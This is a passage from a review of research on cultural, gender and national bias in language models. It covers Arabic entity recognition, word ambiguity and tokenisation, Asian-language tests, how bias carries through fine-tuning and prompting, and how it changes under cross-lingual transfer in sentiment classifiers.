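To find out where the bias comes from, Naous and colleagues trained a simple model on each of six Arabic text collections. Each model predicts a word from the three before it by counting word sequences in its collection, so its Cultural Bias Score depends almost entirely on the text. Arabic Wikipedia scored highest, followed by international news and then web pages. Two collections of local news and one of tweets scored lowest.

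Almost half the articles in the international collection came from outlets such as the BBC, CNN and Euronews, which explains the news result. Wikipedia's score is a bigger problem for developers because they often treat Wikipedia as their best source. A large share of its Arabic articles are about Western subjects.

Naous and colleagues suggest using more local news and tweets to train culturally adapted models, but the results in their table only weakly support this. AraBERT, a BERT-type model for Arabic, comes in versions with and without further training on 60 million tweets. In the Arab contexts, the extra training raised the smaller model's score by about one point and lowered the larger model's by less than two.

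### The same entities in Arabic and English

If models fail on Arab entities because they have read too little about them, they should also fail on them in English. Naous and Xu (2025) tested this in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* using CAMeL-2, a dataset of 58,086 entities and 367 contexts. Each entity and context appears in both Arabic and English, so the researchers could change the language and keep the content the same.

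The table gives F1 scores for name recognition by the large version of XLM-R.

| Type of entity | Arabic text, Arab entities | Arabic text, Western entities | English text, Arab entities | English text, Western entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 64 | 91 | 90 | 96 |
| Women's names | 62 | 83 | 98 | 96 |
| Men's names | 80 | 85 | 94 | 93 |
| Dishes | 64 | 74 | 92 | 90 |

In Arabic, XLM-R did 27 points worse on Arab places than on Western ones. In English, the gap shrank to six points for places and disappeared or slightly reversed for names and dishes. If a model recognises a Syrian village in an English sentence but misses it in the Arabic translation, the village's absence from the training data can't be the only explanation.

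The Arabic and English versions of the classifier learned from different labelled examples, which might explain part of the contrast. But Llama 3.3, a chat model that the researchers prompted without further training, showed the same pattern when asked to extract the place from a passage. In Arabic it correctly extracted 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones, and in English it correctly extracted 99% and 100%. The pattern is weaker for other types of entity. Llama extracted Arab drinks and authors slightly better than Western ones in Arabic, and AceGPT, a model with extra Arabic training, was nine points better on Arab dishes.

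### Rare entities and very common ones

Naous and Xu examined four possible causes, starting with rarity. They counted how often each entity occurs in mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Models did badly on entities with fewer than ten occurrences, especially people's names and dishes in Arabic. Accuracy then rose with frequency, as expected if a shortage of data causes the errors, and was best between roughly 1,000 and 100,000 occurrences.

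Above a million occurrences, accuracy fell again, and much more steeply in Arabic than in English. A shortage of data can't easily explain that. The researchers found that many of these very common entities had names that were also ordinary Arabic words. For example, one model extracted the dish makloube, whose name also means "flipped", from an English passage but missed it in the Arabic one. It found lasagne in both, because "lasagne" has no other meaning in Arabic.

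A frequency count includes every use of a string, whatever its meaning. Suppose a village's name also means "proposed", and only 2,000 of the word's two million occurrences refer to the village. Without context, the odds that the word means the village are about 1 to 1,000. If the rest of the sentence favours a place over an adjective by 100 to 1, the odds are still only about 1 to 10. A Western town whose name has no second meaning avoids this problem, even if the name occurs only 20,000 times.

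This is still a shortage in a sense, because few of the model's training sentences use the word as a place name. More Arabic text of the same kind might help the model learn which contexts signal a place. But it would add both meanings in the same proportion, so the model's initial odds that the word means a place would stay the same.

### Words with several senses

To test this explanation, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which had other meanings. The largest models extracted nearly 90% of the names that had no other meaning, but barely 70% of those that did. Bigger models did better on both kinds of name.

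The countries differed in the same way, with Llama's accuracy falling to between 40% and 60% where most place names are also ordinary Arabic words. Accuracy was highest in the Comoros, whose place names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic. The same is true of Beirut, whose name goes back to Phoenician. Nearly all Western place names are foreign words spelled out in Arabic letters, and Llama got about 90% of them right whichever country they were in.

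English has fewer such clashes, and capital letters resolve many of them, as with the name Mark and the verb "mark". Arabic has no capitals. Naous and Xu measured the difference with entropy, this time in bits. A word that is always a noun scores zero, and a word that is a noun half the time and an adjective the other half scores one. Common first names averaged 0.80 bits in Arabic, 0.27 in English without capitals and 0.10 with them.

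The same problem could arise in Nigerian English, although this research doesn't cover it. Sunday, Blessing and Precious are common first names in Nigeria, and people often leave out capitals in text messages. A system that has to find the person in "sunday has not fixed the meter" may mistake the name for the day of the week.

### Other languages in Arabic script

Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use the Arabic script, and a multilingual model learns from all of them. A string that names a Moroccan town can be an everyday word in Persian. Naous and Xu found that accuracy was lower for Arab places and dishes whose names were more common strings in these other languages. The effect was weaker for people's names, perhaps because they are also people's names in Persian and Urdu.

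Overlap with other languages is hard to separate from the previous cause. Persian and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so a string that is common in Persian is often an ordinary word in Arabic too. ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, had a gap of 29 points between Arab and Western places, slightly larger than XLM-R's, so overlap with other languages can't be the main reason for ARBERT's gap.

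Sharing tokens between languages also has benefits. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained two-language models with different amounts of shared vocabulary. Models with shared tokens did better on sentence reasoning and question answering than those with separate vocabularies, and more overlap generally helped. These tests don't focus on unusual names, so both findings may be right. Giving each language its own tokens to avoid misreading a few place names would probably do more harm than good.

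### Entities that fit in one token

Naous and Xu found that models did worst on the names of Arab places when the name was a single token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word. Models did better as the number of tokens rose, whereas the African results might suggest that names split into more tokens are harder.

These errors arise because the tokenizer merges frequent strings first, and many of the most frequent Arabic strings that name places are also ordinary words. Such a word gets the same token whether it means "proposed" or names a village, so the model can tell the two apart only from context. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on single-token names, and those with very large ones did much worse. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which has 93,000 Arabic tokens.

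It isn't certain that the tokenizer causes models to misread local names. Single-token names are also the most frequent and the most ambiguous, and Naous and Xu compared existing models, which differ in more than vocabulary. Retraining one model with several vocabularies would settle the question. Until someone does that, a team choosing a model for Arabic shouldn't assume that the one with the fewest tokens per word is best at finding local names.

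### Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. The team collected 19,530 entities and 2,173 contexts and tested the models Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3.

Cultural Bias Scores were mostly between 30% and 40% in contexts that only local entities fit. These scores are better than those in the first Arabic study, but the models were also newer. The scores rose only slightly in neutral contexts, so cultural cues again had little effect. They ranged from about 5% for Chinese and Pakistani food to about 75% for Japanese and Vietnamese authors. Translating the contexts into English usually made the scores worse, whereas in CAMeL-2 it had improved most of them.

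Qwen, from China, scored best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Llama did better than Qwen in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. In each case the better model had more tokens in the language's script. Naous and colleagues take this as a sign of more training text. That is plausible, but their scoring method may also contribute, because it multiplies the probabilities of an entity's tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a one-token name gets 0.1 and a three-token name gets 0.001. A vocabulary that splits local names into more tokens than foreign ones therefore lowers the probability of the local names, which by itself raises the bias score.

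The researchers also repeated the extraction test. The table shows accuracy on local entities minus accuracy on Western ones, in percentage points, with the text in the local language.

| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Japanese | +8 | +19 | +9 | +16 |
| Korean | +10 | +16 | +14 | +8 |
| Vietnamese | −14 | −14 | +3 | +4 |
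| Urdu | −5 | −5 | 0 | +21 |
| Hindi | +10 | +4 | +12 | +7 |
| Malayalam | +13 | +4 | +11 | +9 |
| Marathi | +11 | +2 | +13 | +4 |
| Gujarati | +14 | +6 | +13 | +7 |

Most of these numbers are positive, so the models usually found local entities more easily than Western ones, the reverse of the Arabic result for places. Llama and Gemma also tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment.

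Part of the local advantage may come from how the researchers built the lists. Wikidata had no Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi or Gujarati written form for many Western entities, so annotators supplied one. Some of those spellings may never have appeared in a model's training data. This explains the Japanese and Korean results less well, because written forms of Western names are much easier to find in those languages. The researchers did not repeat the word-sense analysis, so it is unknown whether ambiguity causes the losses in Vietnamese and Urdu.

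Even within one language, the direction of the bias can depend on the model. In Urdu, Llama was five points worse on Pakistani entities than on Western ones, while Gemma was 21 points better. A team working in Urdu would have to run the test on the model it plans to use, because another model could have the opposite bias.

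## How bias reaches a decision system through fine-tuning or prompting

If a language model generates poorer life stories for men with Arab names, a hiring screen built on it may or may not also give those men lower scores. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes in a base model carry over into the finished system and cause harm there. A weaker version is only that the base model is the main source of such harms. If either version is true, a team should focus on choosing or repairing the base model; if neither is, the labelled examples used for fine-tuning deserve more attention.

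### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on two tasks by altering RoBERTa, fine-tuning it, and checking whether the finished classifiers became more or less biased.

One classifier assigned an occupation to an online biography, as a recruiter's search tool might. The data held more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation $y$, the researchers compared the true positive rates, which are the shares of biographies the classifier labelled correctly:

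$$\text{TPR ratio}_y = \frac{P(\text{labelled } y \mid \text{works as } y,\ \text{she})}{P(\text{labelled } y \mid \text{works as } y,\ \text{he})}.$$

If the classifier recognises 78% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, the ratio is 0.77.

The other classifier flagged toxic comments, using about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the researchers looked at 50 terms for groups, such as "Muslim" and "gay", and compared false positive rates. For a term $i$,

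$$\text{FPR ratio}_i = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless, mentions } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

A ratio of 3 means that harmless comments with that term get flagged three times as often as harmless comments in general. (The formula printed in the paper describes toxic comments that the classifier missed. This is probably a misprint, because the text defines the measure as above.)

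They also measured the base model's associations. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon" and corrected for how common each pronoun is. For groups, they had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "My Muslim friend is ___" and scored how negative its twenty most likely words were.

The researchers then altered the base model in several ways. They added random noise to the numbers that represent each word, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. They also applied a debiasing method that estimates the direction $v$ in which the model's representations of male and female text differ, and subtracts it from each representation $h$:

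$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma\,(h \cdot v)\,v.$$

At $\gamma = 1$, nothing is left along that direction (the actual method can remove several directions at once). The researchers tried values of $\gamma$ up to 50. In separate experiments, they changed the fine-tuning data instead.

The table shows how closely the finished classifier's biases matched those of the ordinary version. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of bias across occupations or terms did not change.

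| Change | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise in the base model | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise in the base model | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Debiasing the base model (γ = 50) | 0.96 | |
| Equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies | 0.94 | |
| Removing toxic comments that mention a group | | 0.99 |
| Removing all comments that mention a group | | 0.93 |
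| Removing all such comments, no pretraining | | 0.09 |

Debiasing reduced RoBERTa's association between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but the occupation classifier hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was male. A network trained only on the biographies learned nearly the same biases.

The toxicity results are less clear. Noise or the lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The unpretrained classifier was also only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the ordinary one, so its errors are hard to compare with those of a system accurate enough to use.

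### The base model or the labelled examples

Before any controls, the base model's associations correlated with the finished classifier's biases at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. This seemed to give some support to the hypothesis that the classifier inherits bias from the base model. But RoBERTa's pretraining text and the fine-tuning data both come from the internet, and both mention more female nurses than male ones. Each could produce the same bias independently, so the biases could correlate even if the classifier inherited none from the base model.

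Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two influences. For occupations it has the form

$$\log(\text{TPR ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u + \beta_2 d + \text{controls},$$

where $u$ is the base model's association between the occupation and "she", and $d$ is the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. If bias comes mainly from the base model, $\beta_1$ should be positive and larger than $\beta_2$. The researchers found the reverse. A ten-point increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. Reducing the base model's association by 0.3, as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%, and in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts.

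For toxic comments, $d$ is the share of a term's mentions that are in toxic comments. A ten-point increase in $d$ was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. An increase of 0.1 in the base model's negative sentiment, a large difference between terms, was associated with a 3.7% higher rate.

Steed and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuning data explain most of the correlation is too strong for the toxicity task. If the data explained it, adding $d$ to the regression should have shrunk the base model's effect. That happened for occupations, where the effect went from slightly positive to slightly negative. In the toxicity regression, the base model's coefficient stayed at 0.57. With a different measure of the base model's associations, it fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. The labelled examples mattered more in both tasks, but the base model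 probably contributed to the toxicity classifier's bias.

### Why balancing the examples did little

Steed and colleagues removed biographies from the fine-tuning data until each occupation had as many "she" as "he" examples, and the classifier's biases stayed almost the same. Removing comments that mention a group also did little to reduce the toxicity classifier's bias, unless the network had no pretraining. Balancing the fine-tuning data ought to help if those data are the main source of bias.

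The toxicity result is evidence of bias transfer. The pretrained classifier flagged a text consisting only of the word "gay", even though its fine-tuning data didn't contain the word, so the association must have come from pretraining. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa had often seen the word used as an insult on the web. A network without pretraining had no such association, but a small number of labelled comments containing the word were enough to produce one.

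For occupations, balancing the number of biographies by gender seems to fail because their wording also reveals gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and got mostly the same results, and again found that balancing failed. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents most similarly to "he" and "she". This reduced the bias for every occupation, presumably because words such as "mother" had been giving the classifier the same information as the pronouns.

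A team in India could have the same problem with caste. Deleting surnames from job applications might achieve little if the home village, the school and the father's occupation still indicate the applicant's caste. The details to remove would also vary by region, and some, such as the school, may be relevant to the job.

### Bias reduction that survived fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) got a more hopeful result with the same base model in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, discarded the classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task without further bias reduction. The earlier bias reduction still had an effect, so the second round of fine-tuning did not simply overwrite it.

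One of their methods penalises a classifier for relying on words for groups. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2,$$

where $\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the model's output when the word $w$ is deleted from the text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the hate score from 0.7 to 0.2, then $\phi = 0.5$ and the penalty is $0.25\alpha$. Training pushes the network to base its score on the rest of the sentence.

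The researchers tried this with hate speech data from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested the finished classifiers on 25,000 harmless sentences from the New York Times that each mention a group. The table shows the share that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

| Training | Classifier for Gab | Classifier for Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28% | 27% |
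| Other website's data first, without the penalty | 33% | 23% |
| Other website's data first, with the penalty | 25% | 19% |
| Penalty applied directly on the final task | 19% | 16% |

The penalty still helped after a second round of fine-tuning, though less than when the researchers applied it to the final task. Results varied by several points between training runs. But on a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the model with earlier bias reduction had a larger gender gap than one that had skipped the first task. When the researchers combined Stormfront with a set of tweets to reduce two biases at once, the Gab classifier also flagged more of the harmless sentences than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

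Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless tweets in African American English. In the result most relevant to Nigerian or Indian English, reducing this bias on one dataset and then fine-tuning on another lowered the false positive rate from 21% to 19%. Trying to reduce the bias directly on the second dataset raised the rate slightly.

These findings contradict those of Steed and colleagues less than they seem to. The debiasing formula removes a direction from the representations of words, but the model can relearn the same distinction from other words during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues instead trained the network to judge whether a text is hateful, a related task, until words for groups had little influence on the answer. They found that small changes to the weights then had little effect on that influence, so the next round of fine-tuning restored it only slowly. A team could start from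 a classifier already corrected for a similar task, but it would still need to test the result.

### Associations that fine-tuning leaves alone

Fine-tuning can change only what its examples touch. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show this with a simple linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight and turns the total into a probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$. For an example with the correct label $y$, training moves the weights in proportion to

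$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x.$$

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weight unchanged.

Suppose a toxicity classifier has learned a weight of 2 for the word "Fulani", the name of a West African people, from news reports about violence. An engineer fine-tunes it on thousands of American comments, none of which contain the word, so the weight stays at 2. The classifier gives a harmless post with a total weight of −3 a 5% probability of being toxic. Adding "Fulani" to the post raises the total to −1 and the probability to 27%. This would happen even if the American data were perfectly balanced.

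In a real network many words share the same weights, so examples about other groups can change how the network treats this one. Salman and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set, then fine-tuning the network to recognise other things, using pictures without squares. Adding a square to a test picture still changed many of the answers. The effect was smaller when they retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer, and most other kinds of network they tried showed little of it after full retraining.

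They also added the square to random pictures in the new training set, so that it no longer predicted any label. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer. Balancing failed for Steed and colleagues even though they also retrained the whole network. This may be because dozens of words in a biography are associated with gender, while a yellow square is a single fixed pattern.

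Salman and colleagues ran another experiment with photographs of faces. The first training set had mostly old men and young women, so the network learned to associate men with old age. The researchers then fine-tuned it on women only, half young and half old. The network still associated men with old age, because the new pictures included no men. Fine-tuning on labelled complaints from London could likewise leave a model's biases about Kano unchanged. Text classifiers may behave differently from image classifiers, but RoBERTa's response to the word "gay" after fine-tuning on data without it suggests that both have this problem.

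### Nationality errors in summaries

The closest test involving a cultural category was done on summarizing software. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. In one case, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to "Naoki Tsukahara" but left the rest of the text unchanged, including the statement that he was from France. The summary described an athlete born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

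The researchers also prompted the base model BART to complete "[Name] is a citizen of ___". The table compares its success with the errors it made after fine-tuning on a dataset of news summaries.

| Origin of the name | Base model guesses the nationality | Summary wrongly states that nationality |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 14% | 3% |
| Europe | 55% | 13% |
| Asia | 71% | 27% |
| Africa | 35% | 4% |

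Across 15 nationalities, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.80. Fine-tuning on two other datasets reduced the number of errors but gave higher correlations, 0.91 and 0.94. A second base model, PEGASUS, made fewer errors because it mostly copied its summaries from the source, but the correlation was still 0.81. The choice of data therefore affected how often the summaries were wrong, while the base model's associations largely determined whose nationality they got wrong.

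African names led to few errors of this kind, and the base model's associations for them were also weaker. A model with little information about Nigerian names may be less likely to stereotype their owners in this way. The Arabic results on name recognition suggest that the same lack of information can cause other mistakes, such as not recognising that a word is a name.

### Bias in prompted models

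Prompting, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change a model's weights, so there is more reason to expect the model's biases to persist. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study for Apple, tested this with two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and a Mistral model. The test used 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by occupation and refer to one of them as "he" or "she". The model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. In half the sentences, the grammar allows either answer.

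For each occupation $o$, the researchers calculated

$$B_o = P(\text{model chooses } o \mid \text{he}) - P(\text{model chooses } o \mid \text{she}).$$

If a model chooses the mechanic in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 35% of those with "she", the bias is 45 percentage points. This bias was measured twice, first from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then with the sentences posed as multiple-choice questions. The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

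All of these chat models had already had instruction training. But the researchers found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 when they prompted base versions of Mistral and Falcon, and instruction training barely changed the pattern. By contrast, it often made a large difference to the choice of countries that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied, so some associations evidently survive this stage much better than others.

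Prompting can reduce the amount of bias even when the correlation stays high. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers used questions, although the correlation was 0.94. The occupations stayed in roughly the same order, but most of the gaps shrank. For the smaller Llama model, 100 worked examples that contradicted the stereotypes cut the average from 28% to 15%, with a correlation of 0.91. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes made much less difference. An engineer who sees only the correlation could wrongly conclude that the prompt makes no difference to users.

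The correlations for other categories come from the smaller Llama model and a set of questions about social groups. With no worked examples in the prompt, they were 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. With three examples, they rose to 0.82 and 0.66. The correlation of 0.98 for age means little because the researchers compared only two age groups, over five runs, and with two groups a correlation is close to 1 whenever the same group comes out ahead both times. They also reported only the categories with statistically significant results. For a team concerned with culture, the figures for religion and nationality are more relevant than the one for gender, and they vary much more.

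### The objection about repeated sentences

The Apple researchers used the same sentences and the same weights before and after prompting, so the high correlation for gender might show only that a model answers consistently when someone rephrases a question. A hiring screen would apply the model's associations to a quite different kind of text.

Repetition alone can't explain the result, because the researchers also reused the questions about nationality, and there the correlation was only 0.42. For gender, they could reverse the pattern by beginning the prompt with statements that inverted each stereotype, such as a claim that all members of a mostly female occupation are men. The smaller Llama model's correlation then fell to −0.62 on the same sentences.

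But the objection is right that the Apple study's result covers a narrow case. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, measured gender bias in eight small models, using three tests of general associations and three of bias in particular tasks, such as answering questions. When they prompted the models, the correlations between the two sets of tests ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The high figure in the Apple study shows that a bias persists within one kind of judgement, but not that a general test for stereotypes can predict hiring decisions.

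*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) gives some evidence that a model's stereotypes affect its decisions. The researchers trained three open models to unlearn stereotypes, then used separate datasets to test them on socioeconomic decisions. Fairness improved in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models and then observed their decisions, but the training could also have affected those decisions in some way other than by reducing stereotypes.

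### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in whether the weights changed and in how closely the two measures of bias matched.

| Experiment | Weights | Measures before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues, two classifiers | changed | different | 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Kaneko and colleagues, fine-tuned | changed | different | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Kaneko and colleagues, prompted | unchanged | different | 0.29 to 0.44 |
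| Ladhak and colleagues, summaries | changed | closely matched | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, gender | unchanged | same | 0.94 or more |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, religion | unchanged | same | 0.69 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, nationality | unchanged | same | 0.42 |

Leaving a model's weights unchanged, as prompting does, seems to preserve its bias. Kaneko and colleagues compared the same models on the same tests, and prompting gave a higher correlation than fine-tuning in all nine combinations. But with only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so no single figure from that experiment is reliable.

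Whether the bias test matches the task probably matters more than whether the weights change. Ladhak and colleagues changed the weights and still found high correlations, because they tested the base model for the same association that caused the errors in the summaries. A general stereotype test may give a low correlation because it measures something the task doesn't use. The comparison between studies is rough, since Kaneko and colleagues computed correlations across models, while the others computed them across occupations, terms or nationalities within a model. The nationality results in the Apple study also don't fit the pattern.

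Freezing more of a model's weights during fine-tuning doesn't reliably control bias. When Jin and colleagues froze everything except the classification layer, the Gab classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, but the Stormfront classifier flagged about twice as many. Ladhak and colleagues found that training only a small set of added weights cut the nationality errors from 13% to 7% of summaries. Whether freezing helps seems to depend on whether more of the bias comes from the base model or the new data.

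### Caste, tribe and region

These experiments used English text or images, and mostly categories that matter in the United States. Steed and colleagues call their study "very Western-centric". The Apple study takes its occupational stereotypes from American labour statistics. The work on summaries included names from Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania and Vietnam, but tested nationality, not differences within a country. None of the studies tested caste, tribe or region, so applying their results to these categories is an inference.

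The inference is most plausible for associations that fine-tuning doesn't change, because the mathematics is the same whichever group a word refers to. American comments probably contain few mentions of Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, or of the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria, so a classifier fine-tuned on those comments may keep whatever the base model associates with these groups. Fine-tuning in English for use in another language could leave even more of the base model's associations unchanged.

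It is less certain that the base model has strong associations with these groups. Its training data may include too little about them, as seems to be the case with African names. In Rao and colleagues' hiring experiment, names that signal caste made no difference by themselves, although the models still scored Indian candidates lower.

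## What happens when a model is trained in English and used in another language

A team that wants to sort complaints in Hausa may have no labelled Hausa examples, and paying people to label thousands of messages is expensive. With cross-lingual transfer, the team instead fine-tunes a multilingual base model on English examples, which are plentiful, and then runs the classifier on Hausa. Researchers call the transfer zero-shot if fine-tuning includes no examples in the language of use.

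A model trained for a task in English can work in another language because multilingual pretraining tends to give a sentence and its translation similar internal representations. When an English sentence and its Hausa translation have similar representations, a classification layer trained only on English gives nearly the same answer for both. If the representations differ too much, the layer can make errors in Hausa that the English examples don't reveal.

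A team could instead translate the English examples and fine-tune on the translations. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared this approach with direct transfer on tasks that label individual words. It found that direct transfer did better with the large version of XLM-R, partly because correct translations often didn't match how people use the language.

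### Separating the base model from the labels

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) tested whether transfer also adds bias. Its classifiers rated text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), as a company might rate customer reviews. The team built three kinds of classifier for Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English.

| Classifier | Base model | Labelled reviews |
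|---|---|---|
| Local | BERT pretrained in the language of use | 200,000 in that language |
| Mixed | mBERT | the same 200,000 |
| Transferred | mBERT | over 2 million in English |

The local and mixed classifiers learn from the same reviews, so a difference in their bias should come from the base model. The mixed and transferred classifiers share a base model, so a difference in their bias should come from the labels. If the bias scores were 0.05 for the local classifier, 0.20 for the mixed one and 0.22 for the transferred one, the multilingual base model would account for 0.15 of the 0.17 increase and the English labels for the other 0.02.

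The results don't isolate the effect of language as well as the design suggests, because three other differences could also affect bias. The learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) was 100 times larger for the multilingual models, and mBERT has 179 million parameters, against 110 million for the single-language BERTs. There were also ten times as many English reviews as local ones.

### The mean score gap

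The researchers used a swap test, with pairs of sentences such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". They tested gender in all five languages, race in English and Japanese, and attitudes to immigrants in German and Spanish. The Japanese sentences named minorities such as Koreans, while the English and Spanish ones used first names associated with each group.

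If $R(s_i^a)$ is the rating of sentence $i$ with the privileged group and $R(s_i^b)$ its rating with the other group, the mean score gap over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(s_i^a) - R(s_i^b)\big].$$

A positive gap means bias against the minority group (or women, in the gender test), and a negative gap means bias against the privileged group (or men).

An average gap of 0.12 could mean that the model rates 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority one point lower, or that it changes three of every 100 from very positive to very negative, a drop of four points each. The variance of the individual gaps distinguishes these cases, since it is about 0.11 in the first and 0.47 in the second.

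The researchers marked gaps of up to 0.12 on their graphs because earlier tests of English systems had found average gaps no larger than that. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), the companion study that introduced the non-English tests, calls this threshold arbitrary and warns that smaller gaps may still be unacceptable.

### Results in the five languages

| Test | Transferred classifier compared with the local one | Main source of the change |
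|---|---|---|
| Japanese, gender | more biased, against men | multilingual base model |
| Japanese, race | about the same | |
| Chinese, gender | similar average in the opposite direction, with larger errors | English labels |
| German, gender | less biased | multilingual base model |
| German, immigrants | much more biased | multilingual base model |
| Spanish, gender | less biased | multilingual base model |
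| Spanish, immigrants | more biased | English labels |
| English, gender | more biased | multilingual base model |
| English, race | about the same | |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that transfer usually makes bias worse, which is a little strong for these results. Bias clearly increased in four of the nine tests, and in a fifth if the larger errors in Chinese count. It decreased in two, which conflicts with their statement that the transferred models had equal or greater bias throughout.

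The base model was the main source of change in bias more often than the labels were. In English, replacing BERT with mBERT increased gender bias even though no labels were transferred between languages. The average gender gap could favor either group, but for race and immigration, no model had an average bias against the privileged group.

### Ratings that flip between extremes

Two classifiers with the same average gap can make very different mistakes, which a company that looked only at averages would miss. In Chinese, the local classifier mostly changed its rating by one point when the gender changed. The transferred classifier often jumped between very positive and very negative, although its average gap was about the same.

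The German immigrant test also produced extreme errors. With mBERT and German labels, the classifier wrongly gave many sentences about minorities the lowest rating. Replacing the German labels with English ones reduced the bias, but it was still higher than the local classifier's, and many of the remaining errors went from very positive to very negative. If a business used these ratings to decide which customers' praise to publish, a four-point error would hide a review that a one-point error might not affect.

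It is unclear how many of the extreme errors have to do with the protected group. The transferred classifier's only reported F1 score, 0.69, is for English reviews. If it reads Chinese badly, any small change in wording might cause a large jump in its ratings. Swapping two neutral words, such as "neighbour" and "colleague", would show how much the ratings change when no protected group is involved.

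### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and German, articles and many adjectives change form with the gender of a noun. English, Chinese and Japanese have little or none of this agreement. The researchers predicted that mBERT, having learned from both kinds of language, would add gender information to English, Chinese and Japanese and reduce it in Spanish and German.

The results fit the prediction in all five languages. If each result had been equally likely to go either way, all five would match by chance about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but Spanish and German are also both European languages, so something else they share could explain the results. If the same rule holds elsewhere, mBERT should show more gender bias in Indonesian and less in Hindi, which has gender agreement, but this is untested.

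### Random seeds and smaller models

A number called the seed determines the random part of a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The researchers trained each classifier five times, with a different seed each time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was stable, but bias varied substantially between runs, so they combined the five runs by majority vote. A team that deploys a single run can't assume that run has the average bias of the five, so it has to test the run it will release.

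Many companies use distilled models, which are smaller networks trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation reduced racial bias in the transferred classifiers. It also reduced gender bias in the local classifiers, but significantly increased it in the transferred classifiers for German, Spanish and Chinese. F1 fell by about one point on average. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest considering distilled models even when computing power isn't limited, which is reasonable for race but risky for gender when the labels come from English.

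### When pretraining reduced bias

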